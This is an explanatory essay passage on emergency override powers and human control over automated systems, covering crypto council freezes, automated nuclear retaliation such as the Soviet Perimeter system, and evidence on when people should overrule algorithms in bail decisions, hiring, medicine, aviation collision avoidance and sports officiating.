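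How quickly an attack is contained depends on who has the power to intervene. In 52 incidents that Elem and Talmon examined closely, a small group of keyholders typically contained an attack in about 30 minutes and an appointed council in 60 to 90 minutes, while a vote took days or weeks. Votes had the highest success rate, at 88%, compared with 54% for councils and 38% for keyholders. But there were only five votes, and in two of them someone else had already frozen the money. After a $220 million theft on the Sui network in May 2025, for example, the operators of the network's computers froze $162 million by refusing to process the attacker's transactions. A vote backed by 90.9% of the stake then authorised the recovery of the frozen money.

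These powers can reach a single person's property. On 30 October 2026 the Security Council of Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, removed tokens linked to a hack of the Binance exchange from the attacker's address. It used a temporary update that allowed transfers without the owner's signature, according to Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026). The council could take anyone's tokens the same way. Brooks (2026), in *Arbitrum’s $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks*, puts the sum at $30 million and notes that the recovery renewed doubts about how decentralised the network is.

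Elem and Talmon weigh the benefits of an emergency power against its costs. Let *C* be the standing cost of having the power, such as lost trust, *T* the time needed to contain an attack, and *B* the disruption to other users. An attack of type *h* has probability *P*(*h*) and does damage at a rate *D*(*h*). The expected cost is

*C* + Σ *P*(*h*) [*T* × *D*(*h*) + *B*].

Suppose a contract holds $50 million and has a 10% chance each year of an attack that drains $100,000 a minute. Keyholders who respond in 30 minutes would limit the loss to $3 million, and a council that needs 75 minutes would limit it to $7.5 million. A week-long vote would end after all $50 million was gone. The expected yearly losses are therefore $300,000 with keyholders, $750,000 with the council and $5 million with the vote. If disruption is the same in each case, keyholders are better than the council as long as their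 standing cost is less than $450,000 a year higher.

However, the formula assumes the same probability of attack no matter who holds the emergency powers, and the main objection to those powers is that they create new ways to attack. If thieves have a 1% chance each year of stealing the keyholders' keys and emptying the contract, the expected loss rises by $500,000. The slower council is then the better choice, provided its own keys are secure.

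In October 2024 attackers compromised the hardware wallets of people who held signing keys for Radiant Capital, a lending service, and took $50 million. Radiant's council needed nearly two hours to pause the service everywhere. Putting override power to a vote does not protect it if votes are cheap. White's *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* describes how someone spent $20,200 on voting tokens and used them to win control of two applications holding $9.5 million. The attacker got away with $1.8 million before network operators used a different override to limit the theft. They halted Neutron and then a connected network, Cosmos Hub, which stayed down for about 24 hours.

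The rightful holders of an emergency power can also use it for purposes that users did not expect. In January 2026, Tether, which issues a digital currency pegged to the dollar, froze $182 million in wallets linked to Venezuela's state oil company. Whether or not the freeze was justified, it served a different purpose from stopping a hack. A company with this power will also find it hard to tell a government that it is unable to freeze funds.

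A narrower power reduces these risks. Someone who steals a key that can only pause a service may hold its users to ransom, but cannot take their money directly. A narrow power can also fail. During the Balancer attack, the Sonic network froze the attacker's addresses within two hours but left open another way to approve transfers, and 78.5% of the funds escaped. StakeWise, also caught up in that attack, had a broader power. Its seven-member emergency group recovered $20.7 million by destroying tokens in the attacker's wallet and issuing replacements. The team then called a vote on giving that power up.

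## Does automating nuclear retaliation make a threat more believable?

Automation can probably make a nuclear threat somewhat more believable if the opponent knows about it and thinks it is switched on. The evidence comes from surveys about an imaginary crisis, because there is no real case to study. Nobody could stop Compound's program quickly, which was a misfortune for Compound, but a leader making a nuclear threat can see the same property as an advantage.

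### Why an opponent might not believe the threat

A surprise attack might kill a country's leaders or cut their communications before they could respond, so an opponent may doubt that the country could retaliate. It may also doubt that the country would choose to. Suppose country A threatens a nuclear strike if country B defends a small ally. Once B has done so, a strike would bring nuclear retaliation on A's own cities, so A's leaders would have strong reason to hold back. The threat is useful only before B acts, so this is a case of time inconsistency, like the promise to build no levees.

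Automation could remove either doubt. A system that detects an attack and launches missiles on its own needs no surviving leader, and it does not factor in the harm to its own side unless its programmers include it. Leaders have other ways to make a threat look dangerous, such as putting missiles on high alert or letting junior officers fire them. But Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) point out in *Delegating Destruction* that a person must still decide to launch in each case. They also describe a long dispute about whether nuclear threats work at all, except in self-defence.

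A rough calculation shows what an effective threat requires. Let *V* be what the opponent gains by crossing a red line and *D* the damage a nuclear strike would do to it. Let *p* be the chance of a strike if it crosses the line, and *q* the chance of an accidental strike if it does not. The opponent is better off crossing if *V* − *pD* is greater than −*qD*, which means that

*V* > (*p* − *q*)*D*.

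Deterrence therefore depends on the gap between *p* and *q*. If *V* is 20 and *D* is 100, the gap must be at least 20 percentage points. A leader with a 10% chance of launching after a violation and no chance of launching by accident will not deter this opponent, but a machine with a 40% chance of launching after a violation and a 5% chance of malfunctioning will. If the machine's chance of malfunctioning were 30%, however, its gap would be 10 points, the same as the leader's. The opponent would have no more reason to back down than under the leader, and everyone would be in more danger.

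### Perimeter kept people in the bunker

The Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to retaliate if an American attack killed its leaders. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, rely largely on interviews with former Soviet officials, whose accounts differ in places. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, also drew on interviews with people who had designed and operated it. Together they describe the following sequence:

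1. In a crisis, the General Staff, the highest military body, activated the system by sending a message to a radio bunker near Moscow. The message contained part of the codes that unlocked the missiles.
2. Sensors monitored light, radiation, seismic shocks and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If they detected one, the system checked whether it was still in contact with the General Staff.
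4. If no order to halt arrived within a set time, somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour, the system transferred launch authority to duty officers in the bunker.
5. The officers launched communication rockets, which flew over the missile fields for about half an hour and transmitted the order to fire. The missiles could then launch without any action by their local crews.

Soviet forces rehearsed this on 13 November 1984, when a rocket relayed the launch order to a missile in Kazakhstan and the missile flew to a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula. American intelligence tracked both launches, but Blair writes that they looked like an unremarkable test. West Hawaii Today (2012) reports that the "partially automatic" system went on combat duty in 1985. Some former officials said the Soviet Union never deployed a dead hand, though they may have meant a fully automatic one.

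Accounts also differ on how much the people in the bunker decided. Horowitz and colleagues say that a human made the final decision to launch. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, mentions three officers whose job was to launch the rockets. In Blair's version, a small team only had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures", which is closer to Hammond and colleagues' description. Even a team with no formal right to override a launch might have been able to stop it by refusing to carry out the procedures.

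The human step made retaliation less certain. Officers who believed their country was already in ruins might have concluded that killing millions of Americans would achieve nothing. But an attacker could hardly have counted on the officers refusing to retaliate, so the step probably weakened deterrence only slightly, and it gave some protection against faulty sensors.

Secrecy was a much greater handicap. The Soviet government did not tell the United States about Perimeter, so the system was useless as a threat, just as a hidden bet would have been useless to Schelling's house buyer. In the 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, a Soviet doomsday machine likewise fails to prevent a war because its builders have not announced it yet.

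According to Horowitz and colleagues, former Soviet officers gave a different reason for building Perimeter, which was meant to influence their own leaders. Without it, a leader who received an ambiguous warning might feel he had to launch at once or lose the ability to do so. With Perimeter switched on, he could wait for better information, because retaliation would follow even if he died. This made the system more like an insurance policy than a commitment device, and its secrecy did not reduce that benefit.

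Keeping Perimeter secret still carried a risk, since an enemy who did not know about it might have attacked the Soviet leadership in the hope of preventing retaliation. *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) reports that after the United States learned of the system, it signalled that it would not target Soviet leaders directly. The paper also cites a former commander of Russia's missile forces who said Perimeter had been improved and was still working.

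A government can solve the same problem without a machine. Blair reports that the United States authorized military commanders to retaliate if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Such arrangements existed from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s.

### The Estonia experiments

Perimeter was designed to respond to a nuclear attack. Schwartz and Horowitz tested a more aggressive use of automation, in which a country threatens a nuclear strike to protect a conquest. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Vladimir Putin announces that Russia will launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia.

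Participants read one of two versions of this threat. In the non-automated version, Putin would make the final decision. In the automated version, Russia's AI systems would launch a weapon if they detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft, and a computer would make the final decision. Both versions stated that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed Putin's order, and the automated one added that the system was on.

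The second study dropped the sentences about who would make the final decision, because a real automated system might include an override. The third used this milder wording with Members of Parliament. Since few MPs took part, each read both versions in random order.

| | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 UK citizens | About 1,060 UK citizens | 117 MPs |
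| Date | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher with automation | Higher | About 39% in both versions |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower | Lower, but not significantly | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

In the first study, 20% of people who read about the automated threat strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9% of those who read the other version. But 42% to 47% of each group supported crossing it. Automation did not significantly increase support for military spending or for keeping Britain's nuclear weapons, possibly because both versions were already alarming.

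The first study's results are puzzling given the calculation above. Automation raised *p*, the perceived chance of a strike after a violation, by 12.3 points, but it raised *q*, the chance of an accident without one, by slightly more. The gap between them did not widen, so people had no more reason than before to respect the red line. They may have assumed that backing down would end the crisis and that Russia would then switch the system off. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident could itself persuade a country to back down, but that would work only if backing down reduced the risk.

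The MPs' answers are puzzling in a different way, because automation made them less willing to resist the threat even though they found it no more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar technology, and so more anxious to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought voters would forgive a retreat more readily if a computer controlled the missiles.

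Experiments like these can show whether a change in wording affects people's answers. The two public studies randomly assigned each person a version to read, so differences between the groups are probably due to the automation. The experiments cannot show what a government would do in a real crisis, when ministers would consult allies and generals, and their own lives might be at stake. Survey respondents risk nothing by choosing the brave answer. The 12.3-point effect was also measured in only one scenario with one wording, so its direction is more likely to hold in other crises than its size. The MPs' results are less certain still, because there were only 117 of them and they could see which detail had changed between the versions, although Schwartz and Horowitz cite research in support of this design.

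The scenario also removes the main practical difficulty, which is proving that the automation exists. Horowitz and colleagues compare a country that cannot prove it to a driver in a game of chicken who tears out the steering wheel but cannot throw it out of the window, so the other driver doesn't know he has lost control. A test launch would show that the system can fire, but not that its owners have no way to switch it off. Schwartz and Horowitz expect even a doubtful claim to have some effect, because the opponent cannot rule it out, but their experiments did not test this.

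### What the Petrov incident proves

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system called Oko reported, with its highest level of confidence, that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to tell his superiors whether an attack was under way. He later recalled "a funny feeling in my gut" and said he had put the odds of a real attack at 50/50. He correctly reported a malfunction.

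The Petrov incident shows that a warning system can report a false alarm with high confidence and that a person can catch the mistake, but it provides little evidence of how often people would. By his own account, Petrov was guessing. Another officer might have guessed differently or, like the American missile crew in Iraq in 2003, trusted the machine. It is also uncertain whether Petrov prevented a war, since Soviet leaders would still have had to order a launch. The known cases are a biased sample too, because if an officer had passed on a false alarm and a nuclear war had followed, there might be no historians left to record it.

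A human check also has a drawback, because someone who dismisses false alarms may dismiss a real one. How much this matters depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose that a real attack comes once in 1,000 years on average, that the system detects 99% of real attacks, and that it gives a false alarm once in ten years. Only about one alarm in 100 would then be real, and a machine that launched at every alarm would probably start a war by mistake within a couple of decades. These figures are invented, and nobody can measure the true ones because no country has ever attacked another with nuclear missiles.

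Petrov's experience is a better argument against launching on a warning than against Perimeter. As Horowitz and colleagues describe it, Perimeter waited for a nuclear explosion and a loss of contact with the General Staff. A false satellite alarm would have produced neither.

### The proposal for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin proposed a system without that safeguard. They argued that new weapons were leaving American leaders too little time to respond. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States and one from a submarine about 15, but a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive within six. They suggested that the president could choose responses to various attacks in advance. An AI system would then detect an attack, select one of the approved responses and order it. Field notes that the system would not necessarily wait for an explosion, because it would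 act on its own assessment of incoming weapons.

Lowther and McGiffin also discussed three alternatives. The United States could put more of its missiles on trucks and trains, so they would survive a surprise attack. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent. Or it could place weapons close to its adversaries, who would have just as little time to react and might agree to negotiate. They acknowledged that AI had failed many times, and wrote that whichever solution the country chose, their main concern was the shrinking time to decide.

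O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied that they had exaggerated the threat. Over long distances, Russia's new hypersonic glider is slower than an ordinary ballistic missile, so it gives leaders more warning. Cruise missiles from submarines could hit Washington with little notice, but that had been true for decades. O'Brien also argued that an automated system would depend on information that an enemy would try to falsify before a war and cut off once the war began. He did, however, want AI to help analysts. Before the Cuban missile crisis, the CIA had photographs of a Soviet ship loading cargo at a nuclear storage site and later unloading in Cuba, but nobody connected the photographs until January 1963.

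Some of O'Brien's doubts about how well AI copes with ambiguous information are now out of date, but better models do not solve every problem he and others raised. Horowitz (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that developers would still have to train a warning system on simulated attacks, because there are no real ones. A government that trusted such a system might also employ fewer people to check it.

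The most damaging reply is that the United States does not need to launch quickly. Some of its missile submarines are always at sea, where they would survive a surprise attack and could retaliate later. Lowther and McGiffin object that this means absorbing a first strike, with terrible loss of life. But a faster launch would not stop missiles already in the air. Automation would save those lives only if it deterred the attack, and an enemy who expects the submarines to survive already has good reason to expect retaliation.

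The argument for automation is stronger for countries whose weapons might not survive a first strike. Horowitz expects governments that are more confident in their ability to retaliate to take fewer dangerous risks with AI. In 2019, he and his colleagues reported that Chinese officials worried more about missing an attack than about a false alarm. A country in that position has more to gain from a system like Perimeter, and perhaps more reason to accept its mistakes.

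Even such a country has other options. O'Brien recommends mobile command posts, backup communications and mid-air refuelling for the president's aircraft. He also suggests sending submarines to sea with a "letter of last resort", which contains instructions for the commander if the government no longer exists. The letter serves much the same purpose as Perimeter without relying on sensors or software.

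### Pledges of human control in late 2026

At least four of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly stated that people will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France did so in a 2022 paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In May 2024 an American official urged China and Russia to make similar statements, according to The Japan Times (2024). China did so that November in an agreement with the United States. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) calls the agreement "a valuable first step".

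Schwartz and Horowitz report that Russia has not made such a pledge. They also do not name India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea among the states that have.

These statements are not binding. In November 2026, Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* noted that governments had found it fairly easy to disavow AI launch decisions but had made no formal commitments to renounce them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's 2026 review conference ended in May without an agreed outcome. On 4 December, the 75 countries that have joined a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. All nine of those states had boycotted that treaty's conference, according to Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

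Governments also have not agreed on what human control means. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) found little clarity about that term or related ones such as "human-in-the-loop". Without a definition, a government could argue that even Perimeter complied, since officers in a bunker had to act before any missile could launch. A president who has six minutes to approve a machine's recommendation also has formal control. Kimball warns in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that an algorithm may give commanders under pressure a list of options that leaves out better ones.

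Sources disagree about how urgent this is. Kimball describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to add AI to nuclear command systems, while Scharre and Depp think it is a low priority for the Pentagon at present. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026), a speech given that July, quotes the head of US nuclear forces as saying that AI had become "integral" to their mission for analysing data. Using AI to analyse data is very different from letting it launch missiles, but it could affect what a president believes when deciding whether to launch them.

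Kimball wants the major nuclear powers to formally commit to human control, ideally in a binding agreement, and to discuss technical barriers that would stop AI from escalating a conflict. Such an agreement would be hard to verify, just as an automated threat is hard to prove, because both depend on software that outsiders cannot inspect. The Estonia experiments suggest that a government might gain from breaking its pledge in a crisis. It might gain just as much by pretending to break it, if its opponents could not tell the difference.

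## When is it better to forbid people to overrule the machine?

Forbidding overrides is better when people would overturn more correct verdicts than wrong ones, or when a verdict protects people only if everyone obeys it. We cannot tell from Petrov's decision in 1983 whether a ban would have been wise, because one good override does not show how many bad ones the same freedom would produce.

### The broken-leg problem

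The American psychologist Paul Meehl described the basic difficulty in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Suppose a formula based on a professor's habits gives a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore the formula. It doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare to appear in its data.

Meehl still thought people should seldom overrule formulas. He had reviewed about 20 studies comparing clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical rules, and the rules did as well or better in nearly all of them. In 1989 he, Robyn Dawes and David Faust wrote that clinicians who are allowed to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, so they make more wrong corrections than right ones. A broken leg is a decisive fact that anyone can verify and that the formula lacks, but a feeling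 that this patient is somehow different can seem just as compelling without meeting any of those conditions.

The arithmetic is unforgiving. Suppose a formula gives yes-or-no verdicts and is right in a share *a* of cases. An official overrides a share *h* of its wrong verdicts and a share *f* of its right ones. Her overrides improve the total only if (1 − *a*)*h* is greater than *af*, which means that

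*h*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*).

If a formula is right 90% of the time, an official's overrides will correct more verdicts than they spoil only if she is more than nine times as likely to override a wrong verdict as a right one. Out of 1,000 verdicts, 100 are wrong. An official who overrides 60 of those and 10% of the other 900 will fix 60 cases and spoil 90. For a formula that is right 99% of the time, the ratio must exceed 99. An official whose overrides improved on a crude formula may therefore do harm once her employer installs a better one, even if her skill has not changed.

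The ratio she needs is lower when leaving a wrong verdict in place does more harm than overruling a right one. If it does five times as much harm, the ratio she needs against the 90% formula falls from 9 to 1.8.

### Judges who override a risk score

Bail decisions provide some of the best field evidence on overrides. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. Judges could override it for any reason. They overrode 12% of its release recommendations and 54% of its detention recommendations, or 18% overall.

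It is hard to tell which of these overrides were mistakes, because only people who are released can miss court or be arrested again. Suppose the algorithm would release 100 people. A judge detains 10 of them, and 9 of the 90 she releases miss court or are arrested again. If she had released all 100, the total would have been between 9 and 19, depending on how many of the 10 detainees would have done the same, and her court records cannot narrow that range. When Angelova and colleagues assumed first that every detainee would have behaved well and then that none would have, they got a range of 0% to 98% for the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm.

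They narrowed it by using the court's assignment of cases, which was close to random among the judges who might be on duty at a given time. Lenient judges released people whom stricter judges would have detained, so the researchers could see how such people tended to behave. They used the differences across judges to estimate what would have happened if everyone below a given risk score had been released. They then compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants, so that leniency alone would not make a judge appear less accurate.

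By this measure, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. The 10% who did better than the algorithm had similar politics and years of experience to their colleagues, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

The two groups used the facts the algorithm uses similarly but used other information differently. In a survey, the more skilled judges gave more importance to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less skilled gave more to demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing the case of somebody else arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

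These judges had few chances to discover a decisive fact that the machine hadn't taken into account. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. A judge who questioned defendants at length might do better.

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems to conflict with this result. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 1,900 bail hearings in which chance determined whether the judge saw a risk score and its recommendation. Seeing the recommendation made the judge slightly more likely to agree with it but no more accurate. Automatically following the recommendation would have produced more mistakes than the judge made, mostly by requiring cash bail from people who would have behaved well without it. Replacing the judge with a language model of the time would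 also have made decisions worse.

Much of the conflict may come from how the two studies treat leniency. In the Wisconsin hearings where the judge did not see the recommendation, the algorithm recommended cash bail in 36% of cases and the judge imposed it in 25%. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted that extra severity against the algorithm, whereas Angelova and colleagues removed such differences before making comparisons. A judge who is worse than a formula at ranking defendants by risk can still make fewer mistakes if the formula's cut-off is badly chosen. An institution that forbids overrides must therefore get both the ranking and the cut-off right, because nobody can relax the cut-off in individual cases.

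Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review this research in *Man and Machine*. They find mixed results in comparisons between judges and algorithms, and little evidence on when overrides help. They also report that, given one defendant who will misbehave and one who will not, a typical pretrial tool gives the first a higher risk score 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Tools this weak leave people plenty of room to improve on them, which makes the results from the mid-Atlantic city more discouraging.

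### Managers who make exceptions to a hiring test

Employers have the same gap in their records, because they see how hired applicants perform but not how rejected ones would have. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) uses data from 15 firms that filled low-skilled service jobs and had adopted an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers could hire whomever they liked, and 445 of them made about 91,000 hires after their firms introduced the test.

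Turnover was costly for these firms. The median worker left after 99 days, having spent the first few weeks in paid training. NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring* estimates that the test increased average job tenure by about 15%.

Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one in the same pool was not hired. They divided this count by the largest number of exceptions the manager could have made to get an exception rate, which averaged 22%. Managers whose rate was one standard deviation above average hired workers who stayed 6% to 7% less time, or roughly a week less for a typical worker. In the firms that recorded output, workers hired by managers who made more exceptions were not more productive either. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something useful, more exceptions should have meant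 better hires.

Some applicants whom a manager passed over got a job at the same firm in a later month, which partly filled the gap in the records. Green applicants who had lost out to a yellow applicant stayed about 4% longer than the yellow applicant did, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Green and yellow applicants who had lost out to a red applicant stayed 12% to 14% longer than the red applicant did.

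The study had no data on job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow-rated applicant after every green-rated one had turned her down would wrongly appear to have made an exception. The result still held in applicant pools with enough greens to fill every vacancy. But it concerns managers who make many exceptions, and a firm that banned all exceptions would lose the good ones too. It might do better to limit how many each manager can make.

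### Staff who caught corrupted scores

Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were better at recognising bad verdicts. They answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which to "screen in" for investigation. From August 2016 a statistical model gave most calls a risk score from 1 to 20. It also labelled the highest-risk calls "mandatory", so staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them.

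The county later discovered a fault that had fed the model wrong information, often a zero for a family that had a history with public services. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with those that staff had seen. Staff screened in 66% of all calls labelled mandatory, but 57% of those labelled that way only because of an error. They were even better at noticing scores that were too low. Among calls with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest.

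The investigations that followed suggest that the staff were right. More than half of the families whose scores in that range were too low later received services, compared with 15% of the other families investigated. However, outcomes are again available only for the cases that staff selected, and the recalculated score is itself a prediction. Staff also sent most of the wrongly labelled calls for investigation, although some may have deserved it for other reasons.

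De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the staff could listen to the call and look up the original records, and had learned to do the job before the scores existed. An employee who sees two earlier investigations where the model's input shows none has something close to a "broken leg", a decisive fact the model lacks. The bail judges mostly had the same facts as their algorithm but weighed them differently. People seem to be more useful for catching wrong or missing inputs than for second-guessing predictions based on correct ones. Future staff who have never worked without a score may be worse at catching these errors.

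### Overruling current AI models

Doctors who use language models have often done worse than the model would have done alone. In a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, summarised in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, doctors scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with access to a model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without access. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that doctors with AI did better than doctors without it in two later trials, one on managing patients' care in 2025 and one on diagnosis in 2026. Doctors with AI did not reliably beat the AI alone in either trial.

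*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), a study of dermatologists, gives enough detail to test the broken-leg inequality. In the study, 46 physicians answered 16 questions each. They then saw an answer from a system called CORA, with its sources, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Judging by the study's counts, about 87.5% of CORA's answers were right, so adopting all of them would have raised accuracy by another five points.

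When only the physician or the system was right, physicians who kept their own answer were right 31 times and wrong 61 times. They were between three and four times as likely to override the system when it was wrong as when it was right. With a system as accurate as CORA, that ratio had to be seven for overrides to correct as many errors as they introduced.

They also accepted advice when they should not have. Among physicians who started with the right answer and then saw a wrong one from CORA, 23 of the 25 who judged that no source supported CORA kept their own answer, compared with 8 of the 23 who thought a source did. These numbers are small, but the effect was larger in the mammogram experiment that the EDPS described. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a wrong suggestion cut the share of correct readings from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and to 46% among the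 most experienced. Forbidding overrides would prevent needless departures from good advice, but it would not help people who accept bad advice, because a ban would make everyone accept it.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, looked for cases where people could help. More than 420 people recruited online and the model GPT-5-mini answered questions on general knowledge, long documents and attempts at deception, among other subjects. The model was right on 68.9% of the questions and a majority of the people on 49.9%. The model was wrong and the people right on only 8.9% of questions, which limits how much combining the two could improve on the model alone. Sending questions to people when the model was less confident raised accuracy to just 69.3%, because the model was often about as confident when wrong as when right.

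The researchers also showed people the model's two most likely answers to questions it was unsure about. This raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. But most of the gain came from people adopting the model's correct answers, and they did not do significantly better on the questions the model got wrong.

People combine advice badly partly because they count the same evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who treat an AI's recommendation as independent of what they already know, although both may rest on the same facts. A doctor who sees a shadow on a scan and then reads that the AI suspects a tumour may think she has two reasons to operate, although the AI based its suspicion on the same shadow.

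The models in these studies are weaker than the best available in late 2026, and better models make the required ratio higher. However, the studies probably understate what people can contribute. An exam question gives the doctor and the model the same few paragraphs. The doctor cannot examine the patient or telephone a relative, and so loses most of the ways to learn something the model does not know. The studies therefore support obeying the model more strongly for written questions than on a hospital ward.

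### Collision avoidance and Überlingen

In the cases so far, an override affects only the verdict that it replaces. An airliner's collision-avoidance system, known as TCAS, gives verdicts in pairs, and a pilot who overrides one of them can make the other deadly. It works as follows:

1. Each aircraft's unit sends radio queries to the transponders of aircraft nearby, and calculates their distance, their altitude and how fast they are approaching.
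2. Between about 20 and 48 seconds before two aircraft would be closest, it warns the crew of traffic so that they can look for it.
3. If the danger persists, it gives an order called a resolution advisory, such as "climb" or "descend", usually 15 to 35 seconds before the closest point.
4. The two units exchange messages to make their orders compatible. When one chooses to climb, the other must choose to descend. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, the unit with the higher transponder address switches.

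Suppose two aircraft are at the same altitude, 25 seconds from colliding, and the collision-avoidance system tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. Both crews take 5 seconds to react and then follow the instruction at 1,500 feet per minute, the usual rate. In the remaining 20 seconds each aircraft moves 500 feet, so they pass 1,000 feet apart. If one crew does nothing, the gap is 500 feet. If one crew goes the wrong way, both aircraft move 500 feet in the same direction and the gap is zero. A crew that goes the wrong way is therefore more dangerous than one without the system, because the other crew expects it to obey.

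On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner carrying many schoolchildren and a DHL cargo Boeing were both at 36,000 feet on crossing paths over Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was handling two workstations alone, and maintenance had disabled part of his warning equipment. He noticed the conflict late and, 43 seconds before the collision, told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, ordered the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

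The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS. In the Tupolev, the co-pilot pointed out that the system was ordering a climb, but the controller repeated his instruction and the crew kept descending. The controller did not know about either TCAS order because the system did not send them to his screen. The aircraft collided at about 34,900 feet, and all 71 people on board the two planes died.

The controller's instruction would probably have worked if the Boeing had stayed level, and TCAS would have worked if both crews had followed it. The planes collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. German investigators blamed the rules as well as the people, finding that international and national instructions on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operating manual described the controller's instructions as the most important protection against a collision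 and TCAS as an additional aid. Aviation authorities had already had a warning in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines jets nearly collided after one crew followed a controller's order to descend instead of a TCAS order to climb. About 100 people were injured in the violent manoeuvre that prevented the collision.

In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, made it explicit in its procedures that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if it contradicts the controller, and must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. Once a crew reports that it is responding to an advisory, the controller must not try to direct that aircraft until the crew reports that the conflict is over.

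The rule lets pilots disregard an advisory if obeying it would endanger the aircraft, for example by causing a stall. Lohmann's model also keeps the override for extreme cases, but this rule describes the danger in physical terms that a crew can check in a second or two. Engineers also changed the software to cope better when pilots disobey. A later version, which Europe made compulsory for airliners by the end of 2015, is better at detecting that both aircraft are moving the same way and reversing one of the advisories.

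### Electronic officiating

Sports offer an easier way to compare how strictly people must follow a machine's verdict, since a replay usually shows the facts minutes later. Tennis, baseball and football have each given a machine authority to decide where a ball went, but they have different rules for overruling it.

At Wimbledon the machine's line calls are final. The cameras place a ball to within a few millimetres, which is better than any umpire can do from a chair, so it makes sense to forbid umpires to overrule close calls that look wrong to them. The missed call in Sonay Kartal's match in 2025 was a different kind of error, because the tracking was off and there was no verdict to dispute. The club responded by removing its operators' ability to switch the tracking off by hand. Two days after Kartal's match, the system called "fault" in the middle of a rally between Taylor Fritz and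 Karen Khachanov. A ball boy was still crossing the court when Fritz began to serve, and the system had not registered the start of the point. As in Kartal's match, the umpire had the point replayed.

The system's measured accuracy of a few millimetres applies only when it is working and doesn't account for how often somebody will switch it off or a ball boy will disrupt it. An umpire allowed to use video replay only after an evident malfunction would have corrected the call in Kartal's match without reopening any of the close calls that the cameras make better than people do.

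In 2026, Major League Baseball reversed the usual roles by letting a machine overrule a human. The umpire still judges whether each pitch passed through the strike zone, but a player can challenge the call, and the machine's ruling is final. Only the batter, pitcher or catcher may challenge, within a couple of seconds and without advice from the bench. A team starts with two challenges and loses one only if the machine confirms the umpire's call.

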